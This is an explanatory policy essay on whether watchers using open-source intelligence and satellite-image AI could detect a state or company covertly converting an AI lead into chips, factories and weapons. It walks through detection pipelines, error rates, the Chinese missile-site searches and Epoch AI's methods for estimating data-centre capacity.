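# Can AI-assisted open-source intelligence expose a hidden effort to turn an AI lead into power?

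## What would be hidden, and what would count as finding it

Open-source intelligence draws on data that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy, such as commercial satellite images, ships' broadcast positions, customs records and social media posts. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) recounts how commercial images and computer vision (software that picks out objects in pictures) made it possible to follow Russian troop movements in public during the war in Ukraine. Research groups such as Epoch AI now use similar data to map data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems.

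A buildout would be harder to catch if somebody were trying to hide it. Suppose one state or company, the *leader*, has better AI than anyone else and quietly starts using it to build chips, factories and weapons. A *watcher*, any trailing government or private group that looks for such a buildout, has weaker but usable AI and access to open data. Could the watcher find the buildout in time for it to matter, or would the leader's better AI keep it hidden?

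### From an AI lead to power

An *AI lead* is the margin by which one actor's AI exceeds its rivals', measured in capability or in months. A lead does little on its own. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons, because it matters through the other things people build it into. *Covert conversion* means turning the lead into compute (chips and the electricity to run them), industrial capacity or military power while keeping rivals from noticing in time to respond.

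*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the most ambitious account of what converting an AI lead into power could achieve, as stated by AI executives and commentators. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far better ones. The better systems would then design new weapons and cyberattacks, possibly ones able to disable a rival's means of retaliation, and the leader could keep its lead indefinitely. Proponents call this a decisive strategic advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a vastly larger economy could produce a thousand times as many warheads as exist today, and that a country that reinvests more of its output, or ignores environmental rules, could pull ahead of the others.

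Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that anyone could get such an advantage, because the leader would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon says a nuclear-armed defender could still use decoys, randomise, disconnect systems from networks or deliver its warheads some other way. These doubts seem strong, but a watcher still has reason to look, since a rival that quietly triples its missile output is worth knowing about even if the increase never proves decisive.

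The lead itself may be almost invisible. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. Satellite images might therefore reveal very little about a leader that only did research. Turning the lead into power on a large scale would be harder to hide, because it takes land, electricity, machinery and people.

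### Why a leader might hide it, and for how long

The literature focuses on fear of attack. Patell and Guest argue that foreign governments might believe an AI-enabled United States would threaten their countries' survival, and might consider preventive war even if the feared capability were technically impossible. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealing and hardening facilities among the ways to make such an attack look unlikely to succeed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if the United States raced to superintelligence, it would need to mislead its adversaries about its progress, which would take very high levels of secrecy.

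The attack itself may be unlikely. Mueller and three colleagues at RAND surveyed the ways AI might lead to war in a paper whose title ends "and Why It Probably Won't". But a leader that doesn't expect war can still have a reason to hide. Even delaying discovery helps, since a rival that hasn't heard of the new factories has no reason to hurry its own or to cut off the supply of parts.

Armed forces have long had to choose whether to conceal or reveal their capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this choice for "clandestine capabilities", which depend on a weakness that the adversary could fix if it knew. Unlike a new tank, a software exploit may stop working once the enemy learns about it and updates the software. A state can't deter anyone with such a capability while keeping it secret, but may lose it by revealing it. In Green and Long's account, the choice depends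 on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond.

| | Adversary could counter it easily | Adversary would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute for it | Hide (US tracking of Soviet submarines, 1960s) | Mixed |
| One of several ways to do the job | Mixed | Show (US radio intercepts after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, 1983) |

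Long explained the submarine case in a podcast episode, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could find Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it had few other sources of the same warning and expected the Soviets to fix the vulnerability easily if they learned of it. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability, and this time they talked about it in Congress because they had concluded that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they knew. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning an American military and industrial capacity they could not match.

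The value of showing a capability also depends on the setting. In a major war, Long said, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, showing a capability may make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Showing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competition, where a state has time to secure the political gain.

An AI buildout fits this scheme only in part. A data centre keeps computing after a rival has photographed it, so exposure destroys the leader's head start but not the capability, unless the rival attacks it. Still, the two variables seem to apply. The leader benefits from hiding the sites while they are few and the rival could still sabotage them, starve them of parts or match them. Once the rival could not catch up even if it knew about the sites, the leader may prefer to reveal them. If that is right,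 the secrecy tends to last only until that point, and a watcher that finds the sites later learns little that the leader was not about to announce.

The leader also doesn't have to hide everything. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state need not choose between concealing and revealing, because it can show what it is able to do and keep the technical details secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe a similar case from the 1980s, when the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. A leader in AI might likewise publicise a dozen data centres and not disclose another.

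Secrecy also has drawbacks. Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practised with may perform badly or not at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, estimate that a project that buries its data centres deep underground would cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and add that expanding the number of chips inside tenfold would then be prohibitively difficult. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that tight security probably means extreme centralisation, which leaves more of the project exposed to a single strike.

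### Who the watchers are

A rival great power has its own satellites, spies and intercepts, so open data is only part of what it sees. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, still wants American agencies to start their analysis with commercial and open sources, then add classified material for verification and context. Of all the watchers, a rival great power can do the most with a warning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and continues with covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or chip factories and hackers quietly degrade a training run. The ladder ends with broader hostilities. The rival could also speed up its own programme or open negotiations.

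A middle power that buys its images from commercial operators has fewer options, although some middle powers are home to a key supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that a single company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The Netherlands, where ASML has its headquarters, could respond to a warning by holding back machines. A country without such a supplier can mostly just try to persuade its allies with its evidence.

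Research groups can act on what they find only by publishing it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, looking only for sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on Epoch's project, treats satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves. Because a research group has to convince strangers, it probably needs better evidence about the same site than a government does, since a government can act on a private suspicion.

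### The data, and how a search goes right or wrong

Open data on a buildout comes in four main streams:

- satellite images, both ordinary photographs and those from radar imaging satellites, which make pictures with their own radio pulses and so work at night and through cloud
- ship movements, which vessels broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) along with their identity
- trade and business records, including customs data, company filings, building permits and suppliers' statements
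- online traces, such as news reports, job advertisements and social media posts

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect several of these to help expose undeclared data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. They expect images and online information to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, but a watcher facing a covert buildout has no right to inspect anything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects less from open sources. It suggests they might work against rule-breakers who are not hiding, but for covert projects it points to informants, intercepted communications and financial intelligence. Neither work tests these informed expectations.

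The leader can use *concealment* and *deception* against all four streams. Concealment removes or masks the signs of a real activity, as when a roof covers a data centre's cooling equipment. Deception produces false signs, such as an empty hall that looks like a data centre, so that the watcher believes something untrue or cannot tell what is true.

Three numbers describe how well a search performs. Suppose a region contains 20 hidden sites and 1,000 ordinary warehouses, and a detector flags 18 of the sites and 5 of the warehouses.

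- *Recall* is the share of real targets that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent places that it wrongly flags: 5 of 1,000, or 0.5%.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real targets: 18 of 23, or 78%.

Precision depends on the number of warehouses in the region as well as on the detector. If the region held 100,000 warehouses, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise 500 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 3%.

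Recall can also vary widely with the target. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer caught every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A single recall figure would have reflected the mix of sites in the sample more than what the classifier could find.

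### Four levels of success

At the lowest level, the watcher *notices a site*, which means learning that something is new or does not match its surroundings. Someone who spots fresh excavation in a hillside, for example, may learn only where and when the digging took place.

*Identifying the purpose* is often harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that methods for detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. Even when a site is clearly a data centre, its use can remain unclear. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, acknowledges that even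 a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much.

The watcher also wants to *measure the scale*. One way is to estimate it from electricity use, since by Scher and Thiergart's figures 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. They also note that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a hidden site might run without the public grid. Counting chips can limit the possible scale even if the watcher hasn't noticed a site. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster but does not show whether one exists.

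Finally, the watcher has to do all this *early enough to act*. Pierson's example is October 1962, when American photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba and gave the president thirteen days. How early depends on the planned response. A government that plans to build a matching industry needs years of notice, while one that plans to expose the leader at a summit may need a week. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify a response, which is reasonable for a study of detection methods, but a method can pass their test and still give its warning too late.

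### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a leader has 9.5 million square kilometres of territory, about the area of China or the United States, and 20 hidden sites of roughly one square kilometre each. On a map divided into one-kilometre squares, about one square in 475,000 holds a site. The watcher doesn't know how many sites there are, or whether there are any. The case is easier for the watcher than it could be, because it leaves out the smallest targets. A 10-megawatt facility fits in about 2,000 square metres, a five-hundredth of the area of one of these sites.

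Lonergan describes a broader dispute over whether AI will bring something like perfect battlefield awareness or act, in the analyst Edward Geist's phrase, as a "fog of war machine". That dispute suggests two rival hypotheses for this case. Under the first, the watcher would find the buildout in time. Twenty large sites would need chips, power, materials and workers, which would leave traces in several streams of data at once, and serviceable AI could read those streams faster than the leader could remove the traces. Under the second, the leader would keep its secret for as long as it needed to. It would know roughly what the watcher looks at, and its better AI would help it mask the real signs and multiply false ones until the watcher either missed the sites or could not tell them from decoys.

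## Searching a whole country from satellite images

In the hypothetical case, the watcher faces 9.5 million squares and does not know which ones hold a site. *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts the area one analyst can review at about 100 square kilometres, while commercial high-resolution satellites photograph millions of square kilometres every day. If 100 square kilometres is a day's work, one analyst would need 95,000 working days to look at the whole country once. Watchers therefore have software scan the images first, and people review what it flags.

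### The steps of a search

An automated search usually runs in this order:

1. The watcher chooses its satellites, normally ones whose images are coarse but cheap and frequent.
2. Software lines up the images, masks the clouds and cuts everything into tiles small enough for a detector to read.
3. The detector scores every tile, and tiles that score above a threshold become flags.
4. A second model re-examines the flags, often with sharper images or more dates.
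5. The watcher orders a new, sharp image of the places that remain.
6. An analyst looks at each of these places and decides what it is.

The order follows from cost. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) lists how often the main satellites photograph a place and in how much detail. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of a place every five to ten days, but each pixel covers ten metres on the ground. The commercial WorldView satellites can resolve half a metre or less, but they typically take a new image of a given place only every one to six months. The company Planet provides daily images at three to five metres.

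At ten metres per pixel, one of the hypothetical sites fills 10,000 pixels, which is enough to detect that someone has cleared the ground. A 10-megawatt data centre of about 2,000 square metres fills only 20 pixels and would be hard for a detector to distinguish from a supermarket.

Finding where to look is generally the slow part, and sharp images are much easier to get once the watcher knows where to point the camera. In *Smartflow*, McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) write that the satellites of their employer, BlackSky, can monitor a place hourly, up to 15 times a day. This is a company's description of its own product, but it fits that pattern.

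### Optical, radar and thermal images

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, including some wavelengths that people can't see. Their images are the easiest to interpret, but the satellites need daylight and a clear sky.

Radar satellites need neither. Walls and metal reflect radio pulses strongly back to the satellite, while flat bare ground scatters most of them away, so a place tends to brighten on radar as buildings go up. *GRASP EARTH* (2022), which presents a tool for spotting changes in radar images, shows this at the Olympic village in Tokyo. The area's average radar echo grew stronger between September 2016 and March 2017, which suggests that construction started in that period. From this radar data alone, an analyst could have dated the start of work to within about half a year.

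Cheap radar images are too coarse to show individual vehicles clearly. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (Harner, Groener and Pritt, 2020) instead measures the texture of the image, which changes when vehicles and equipment are present. It uses images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellite, which covers the globe every 12 days. The method measures activity at a location already chosen, so it is better suited to rechecking flagged sites than to finding new ones.

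Coverage is becoming less of a constraint. According to Energy Daily, the radar company ICEYE has 54 satellites, offers images at 25-centimetre resolution and can capture up to 60,000 square kilometres at once. About 160 captures of that size would cover the hypothetical country, although radar images of such wide areas are generally less sharp.

Thermal satellites measure heat, which may show whether a suspected data centre is running. Satellite Vu launched the first commercial high-resolution one, HotSat-1, in 2023. Analysts and students at Stanford compared thermal images with ordinary ones and concluded that a North Korean reactor that had been dormant was now likely operating. They already knew where the reactor was, so their work doesn't test whether thermal images can help find a data centre.

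### Looking for objects or looking for change

An *object detector* learns what a target looks like from examples that someone has to supply, then searches for more of the same. Once trained, it can find a site in a single image, even years after the builders have left.

A *change detector* compares images of the same place from different dates. It works without a description of the finished site, which is a large advantage when the target is secret. The drawback is that almost everything changes between images. Crops grow, shadows move, snow melts, and the same roof can look different if the satellite was at a different angle.

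Good change detectors therefore don't compare raw pixels. Knight (2022), in *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, describes a Google team that tried four networks on images of Haiti before and after the 2010 earthquake. The best one turned each image into a set of abstract features, then subtracted one set from the other. This made it less sensitive to misaligned images and differences in brightness, and it beat a network that was given only the later image.

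Construction is harder still, because it unfolds over years. Jack Cooper managed SMART, a programme to automate the search for construction, at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to Space Today, his teams had to recognise how different signs fit together over time, because a single sign could mislead them. Dump trucks also drive on highways and park at sites where nobody is building, and green land may turn brown only because somebody has cut down trees.

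Looking for change seems the better starting point for detecting covert conversion, because the watcher may not know what its target looks like. But this approach would miss a leader that put new machines into an old factory without altering the outside. The satellite images might then contain nothing for any software to find.

### Chinese missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) is one of the best-documented tests of a wide search. It covered about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, roughly 1% of the hypothetical country. The targets had a recognisable shape, typically four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. The study included only sites less than about 250 metres across.

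The team had 94 example sites from elsewhere in China. They used software to mirror, rotate and shift each image, making about 9,500 versions of it, and added images of land five kilometres from each site as examples of ordinary ground. They then took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it to distinguish the sites from ordinary ground.

This network was 98.2% accurate in testing, compared with 96.4% for one trained on 2,209 sites from around the world. Each network was tested on the kind of sites it had trained on, and Marcum and colleagues attribute the difference to Chinese sites looking more alike. A watcher might similarly improve its accuracy by studying how one particular leader builds.

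In the search, the network scanned 19.7 million overlapping windows and flagged 9,278 of them. A real site normally produces flags in several neighbouring windows, so software grouped the flags into 2,079 candidate places. Fifteen of those were real missile sites, a precision of 0.7%.

People then accepted or rejected each candidate on a simple web page. The team compared the results with those of students who had searched the area by eye.

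| | By eye: three students with about 700 hours' experience | With the network: four novices | With the network: two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 57 hours, adjusted to the same area | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites found, out of 16 | 12 to 15 | 11 to 15 | 15 each |
| False reports per person | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The novices were about 81 times faster than the experienced students and equally accurate. They needed only 1.2 seconds per candidate, yet accepted 92% of the real sites on the list and only about one in 2,750 of the false ones. The network's very low precision hardly mattered, because people could reject its mistakes so quickly.

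Everyone using the network missed the sixteenth site. The network had flagged it with 99.999% confidence, but in only one window, and the grouping software discarded isolated flags as noise. The network did detect a site whose semicircular layout was unlike any other in the Chinese collection. That site was also one of two missing from the public list the team had started with.

Two features of the test probably make the method look better than it is. The total of 16 includes only sites that somebody had found, so a site that the public list and all the analysts missed would not lower anyone's score. The network also skipped about 5,100 square kilometres, mostly thinly populated countryside, because the available images were not sharp enough. This did not affect its score, since no known site lay there, but a leader with something to hide might well prefer such places.

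At the students' pace, searching the hypothetical country by eye would take about 6,100 hours, or three years' work for one person. A government could do that without AI by assigning fifty people to it for three weeks. With the network, the human work would take about 75 hours, so a small research group could do the search, and could repeat it every few months if it could afford the images.

The students covered about 1,600 square kilometres an hour, far more than the 100 in Stanford HAI's estimate, probably because they were looking for one shape and could ignore everything else. An analyst who has to work out what every unfamiliar building is for goes much more slowly.

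*Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) points out that this method of sliding a window across an image scales badly to small objects, and works for missile sites because they all measure hundreds of metres. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, later improved the search by running separate detectors for the parts of a site and combining their results by location. A site ranks higher if several parts turn up in the right place, which adds a second check based on different evidence from the first.

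### Construction anywhere in the world

A chip factory or an arms plant has no ring of launch pads to identify it. The SMART programme tried to find large building projects of any kind, which is closer to the watcher's problem. IARPA (2022) said the intelligence community didn't have enough people to review the growing volume of images. Cooper added that automated search "won't ever be perfect", but that it could free analysts for harder questions.

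Goldberg and colleagues made their tests more realistic by giving each competing system only the boundaries of a region and a range of dates. The system had to fetch its own images, cope with clouds and mismatched sensors, and return the outline of each construction site with the dates of each phase of work. The tests counted sites over 8,000 square metres, including factories, warehouses, hospitals and blocks of flats, but excluded detached houses, golf courses, solar farms and roads.

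The main dataset covers 25 regions over more than seven and a half years, with 1,174 construction sites labelled in detail. The testers kept eight regions secret so nobody could tune a system to them. A second, rougher set contains more than 28,500 sites across 183,000 square kilometres.

Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, describe one of the competing systems, built by the software company Kitware. It works in two passes:

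- The first pass looks at everything at ten metres a pixel. It merges each year's images from a satellite into one, which removes clouds and passing disturbances, and scores every pixel for signs of construction. It then drops any area smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than eight square kilometres.
- The second pass returns to the remaining places at two metres a pixel. It sorts what it sees into site preparation, active construction and finished work, and throws out a candidate that never shows either of the first two.

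These choices affect what a watcher could find. A 10-megawatt data centre on a tight plot would fall below the size limit and be excluded before the second pass. Merging a year of images also delays the detection of new construction in the first pass. Construction in the dataset takes about two years on average, so a warning that requires a full year of images could arrive when a project is half finished.

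The test was well designed, but the published results give little detail. Crall and colleagues report that their system's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose over 18 months on the secret regions as well as on the training regions. Goldberg and colleagues give no detection scores, though they say that identifying the phase of work and predicting when it would end both remained hard. McVicar and colleagues, who built a rival system, show successful detections in Jacksonville and Christchurch but give no error rates, so readers can't tell how many sites the system missed.

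There is better evidence that such systems can run on a large scale. Space Daily reports that BlackSky's tools from the programme analyse over 30 million square kilometres a month, about three times the area of the hypothetical country. Satellite Today (2024) gives the company's figure as more than 20% of the Earth's surface, and the two figures agree only if "surface" means land. Neither figure measures how accurate the analysis is.

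Even a perfect construction detector would leave the watcher with many sites to sort through. SMART's second dataset has about one construction site for every six square kilometres. At that density, the hypothetical country would contain 1.5 million of them. The researchers may well have picked unusually busy regions, and the count presumably covers several years, but even a tenth of that number would be 150,000. Nearly all of these correct detections would be false alarms for somebody looking for 20 secret sites. Of the four levels of success, SMART automates noticing a site but does little to identify its purpose.

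The labels could also mislead a watcher. SMART treats road tunnels and land that is cleared but not built on as things to ignore, which makes sense for tracking ordinary development. But digging for an underground complex could look much the same from above, and a detector trained on these labels might have learned to ignore it.

### Twenty sites among 9.5 million squares

In the hypothetical case, a detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per square flags 19 of the 20 hidden sites. It also flags about 9,500 of the 9.5 million squares that contain no hidden site. Its precision is therefore 0.2%, which means one flag in 500 is real.

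A second filter now re-examines the flags, perhaps with sharper images. It keeps 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real sites | False flags | Precision | Review at ten minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 20 | about 9.5 million squares | 0.0002% | about 1.6 million hours |
| After the first detector | 19 | about 9,500 | 0.2% | about 1,590 hours |
| After the second filter | 18 | 95 | 16% | about 19 hours |

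The second filter misses one more site but cuts the review by about 1,570 hours. An analyst could finish it in half a working week, and about one flag in six would be a real site.

These rates are assumptions, and the experiments only partly support them. Marcum and colleagues' system produced about 2.3 false candidates per 100 square kilometres, which is 23 times the assumed rate and would mean more than 220,000 across the whole country. Their analysts spent about 1.2 seconds on each candidate, so checking them all would take about 75 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 37,000 hours. The time a person needs to rule out a building therefore matters as much as the detector's error rate, and a plain industrial hall probably can't be ruled out in 1.2 seconds.

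A study of war damage in Syria shows how a detector can score well on one measure and still raise many false alarms. Knight reports that the system achieved an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.9, meaning it would rank a damaged building above an intact one more than nine times in ten. But intact buildings far outnumbered damaged ones, and the average precision was only a little over 0.42. Roughly, more than half of the flags were wrong, even after a second stage had checked each result against neighbouring places and earlier and later images.

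The calculation also assumes that the two filters err independently, so the second is no more likely to flag an innocent square that the first flagged than any other innocent square. That is optimistic if both look for similar things. An unusual warehouse that resembles a weapons plant at ten-metre resolution may also resemble one at two metres. If the second filter kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 1,900 would remain, review would take 320 hours and precision would be 0.9%. The watcher can reduce these shared errors by basing the second check on different evidence, such as radar, heat or images from a different season.

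The hidden sites may not be independent of one another either, because one organisation may have built them all to the same design and with the same precautions. A detector with 95% recall may then find all of the sites or none, depending on whether it can recognise that design, rather than missing about one in 20 at random.

This matters most when the search finds nothing. If the detector's misses were independent, the chance of missing all 20 sites would be practically zero, so an empty result would be strong evidence that there was nothing to find. But if the sites share a design, an empty result may only mean that the detector can't recognize that design. A watcher can partly test for this by checking whether its system finds known secret sites of other kinds that were not in the training data.

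Repeat searches take less work than the first because the watcher can keep a list of the innocent places it has cleared, many of which will set off the detector again. Someone has to recheck those places occasionally, since a leader could convert a warehouse after it has been cleared.

### Targets with few or no examples

Training a network to find rare targets is difficult partly because copies of the few known examples don't add much variety. Marcum and colleagues turned 94 missile sites into almost 900,000 training images. The copies taught the network to recognize a site whether it faced north or south, but they couldn't teach it to recognize a kind of site that was not among the 94.

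Rare targets also make it hard to know how well a detector works. With 16 real sites, one extra miss lowers recall by about six percentage points. The watcher can't measure recall for hidden AI-driven weapons plants, because it has no known examples. It has to test on ordinary factories, or on secret sites that somebody eventually found, which are presumably easier to find than those still secret.

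One response is to train a network on unlabeled images. Kitware's *The Geospatial Intelligence Symposium (GEOINT)* (2023) says that labeling huge satellite datasets by hand is prohibitively expensive, and that networks trained on ground-level photographs transfer less well to satellite images. Developers can instead hide parts of millions of satellite images and train a network to fill them in. To do this well, the network has to learn how roads, fields and buildings usually look.

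An Earth-observation *foundation model* is a large model trained in roughly this way for use in many tasks. It can represent any patch of ground as a short list of numbers, with similar places getting similar numbers. The watcher can then train a detector on a few examples, or search for the places most like one suspicious site.

Crall and colleagues found some support for this approach. Their construction detector improved when they fed it features from a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and it stayed better even after they removed those features and continued training. They present this as a preliminary observation that needs experiments to confirm it. Construction also has thousands of labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the method would find something new.

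Language models that can also read images may help an analyst decide what a flagged place is. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) applies such a model to detected activity, using SMART's construction data and Sentinel-2 images. If this worked reliably, software could do part of the ten-minute review, for instance by describing how a site had developed and listing ordinary explanations for it. That would make it practical to review thousands of flags. But the model can't recover detail that an image with ten-metre resolution never recorded, so a confident description of an ambiguous grey rectangle would be weak evidence.

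Human analysts found the best-known hidden buildout of recent years. In 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, used commercial satellite images to identify more than 100 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in western China. Weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang.

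These finds show that a few outsiders can expose a major military programme while construction is still under way. They don't show that people search better than software, since nobody had compared the two fairly. The silos were also fairly easy to find. They stood in regular grids across hundreds of square kilometres of open desert, and many were covered by construction shelters like those analysts had already seen at a Chinese missile training area. After the Yumen find, analysts also knew what a whole silo field looked like.

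Knowing what to look for is much harder in other weapons work. According to Stanford HAI, the visible signs of nuclear weapons production are so subtle, so varied between facilities and so often deliberately obscured that no automatic method could determine whether a site was making weapons. This was an expert judgement in a seminar announcement, with no measured error rate, and image models have improved since 2024. It also concerns what happens inside a known facility, which is a different task from finding one. Still, a leader's weapons plants would probably pose the same problem, because satellite images may show a building clearly without showing what it makes.

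The silo hunters had some idea of where to look, and a watcher can use similar knowledge instead of searching all 9.5 million squares uniformly. Large factories need roads and workers, and most need a strong power supply. Suppose rules based on these needs exclude 90% of the country, including one of the 20 hidden sites. The first detector would then raise about 950 false flags instead of 9,500, and the searched area would contain 19 hidden sites instead of 20. That is a good trade unless the leader guesses the rules and builds in the excluded area, where it would have to bring in the missing roads and power itself.

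## Finding and measuring AI data centres

Outsiders have tracked data centres more closely than any other part of the AI buildout. In November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The project shows how much outsiders can work out about a building's contents, and how wrong their conclusions may be. It doesn't test how well they could find a hidden site, because few of these were secret.

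### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with company announcements, news reports, other people's databases or social media posts. For example, the New York Times alerted the team to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

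Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, so a sentence or two of text had narrowed the search to one five-thousandth of the hypothetical country before anyone opened an image.

The team found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio. Data centres tend to cluster where power is available, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that distance from large cities matters surprisingly little. A watcher that finds one site should probably search nearby for others.

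Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a factory or warehouse:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- backup generators, which look like rows of long boxes
- an electrical substation nearby, which in China is often inside a building of its own with cables coming out

The team then looks for permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, although this pattern is becoming less reliable for the largest sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

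A covert site would try to avoid both news reports and public permits, leaving a watcher to find it from images alone. In the Federation of American Scientists study of data centres, a trained imagery analyst doubts that this is feasible, because even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without already knowing where they are.

### From fans to chips

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch's estimate takes four steps:

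1. An analyst identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and fans.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates the capacity of each unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up.
3. The team multiplies this by the number of units, then divides by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the *IT power*, the power available to the computing equipment.
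4. The team divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. This gives the number of chips.

As formulas, the last two steps are:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overheads)

If a building had 100 megawatts of IT power and each chip used 1,000 watts, Epoch's usual overhead factor of 1.74 would give about 57,000 chips.

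One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model used these figures to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch doesn't expect every estimate to be that close. The real cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors have been smaller where the team had another estimate to compare with, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But the team had tuned the model using these same comparisons, after larger errors at first, so they are not an independent test. Another analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

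The errors can be much larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The team noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a mistake that only doubled the estimate.

Suppose the watcher finds all 20 hidden sites and estimates 100 megawatts for each, or 2,000 in total. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is probably within about 10% of the truth. But if all 20 sites use the same unfamiliar cooling design, the errors don't cancel, and the true total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000 megawatts.

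Estimating computing capacity from power adds another uncertainty, because chips differ greatly in efficiency. Epoch expresses capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical speed. It estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis gets about 1,180 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia gets about 480. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold the equivalent of 48,000 or 118,000 H100s, depending on its chips. Epoch's *Google Omaha* projects that the whole Omaha campus will have 4.5 times as much computing capacity by late 2028 with only 1.7 times as much power.

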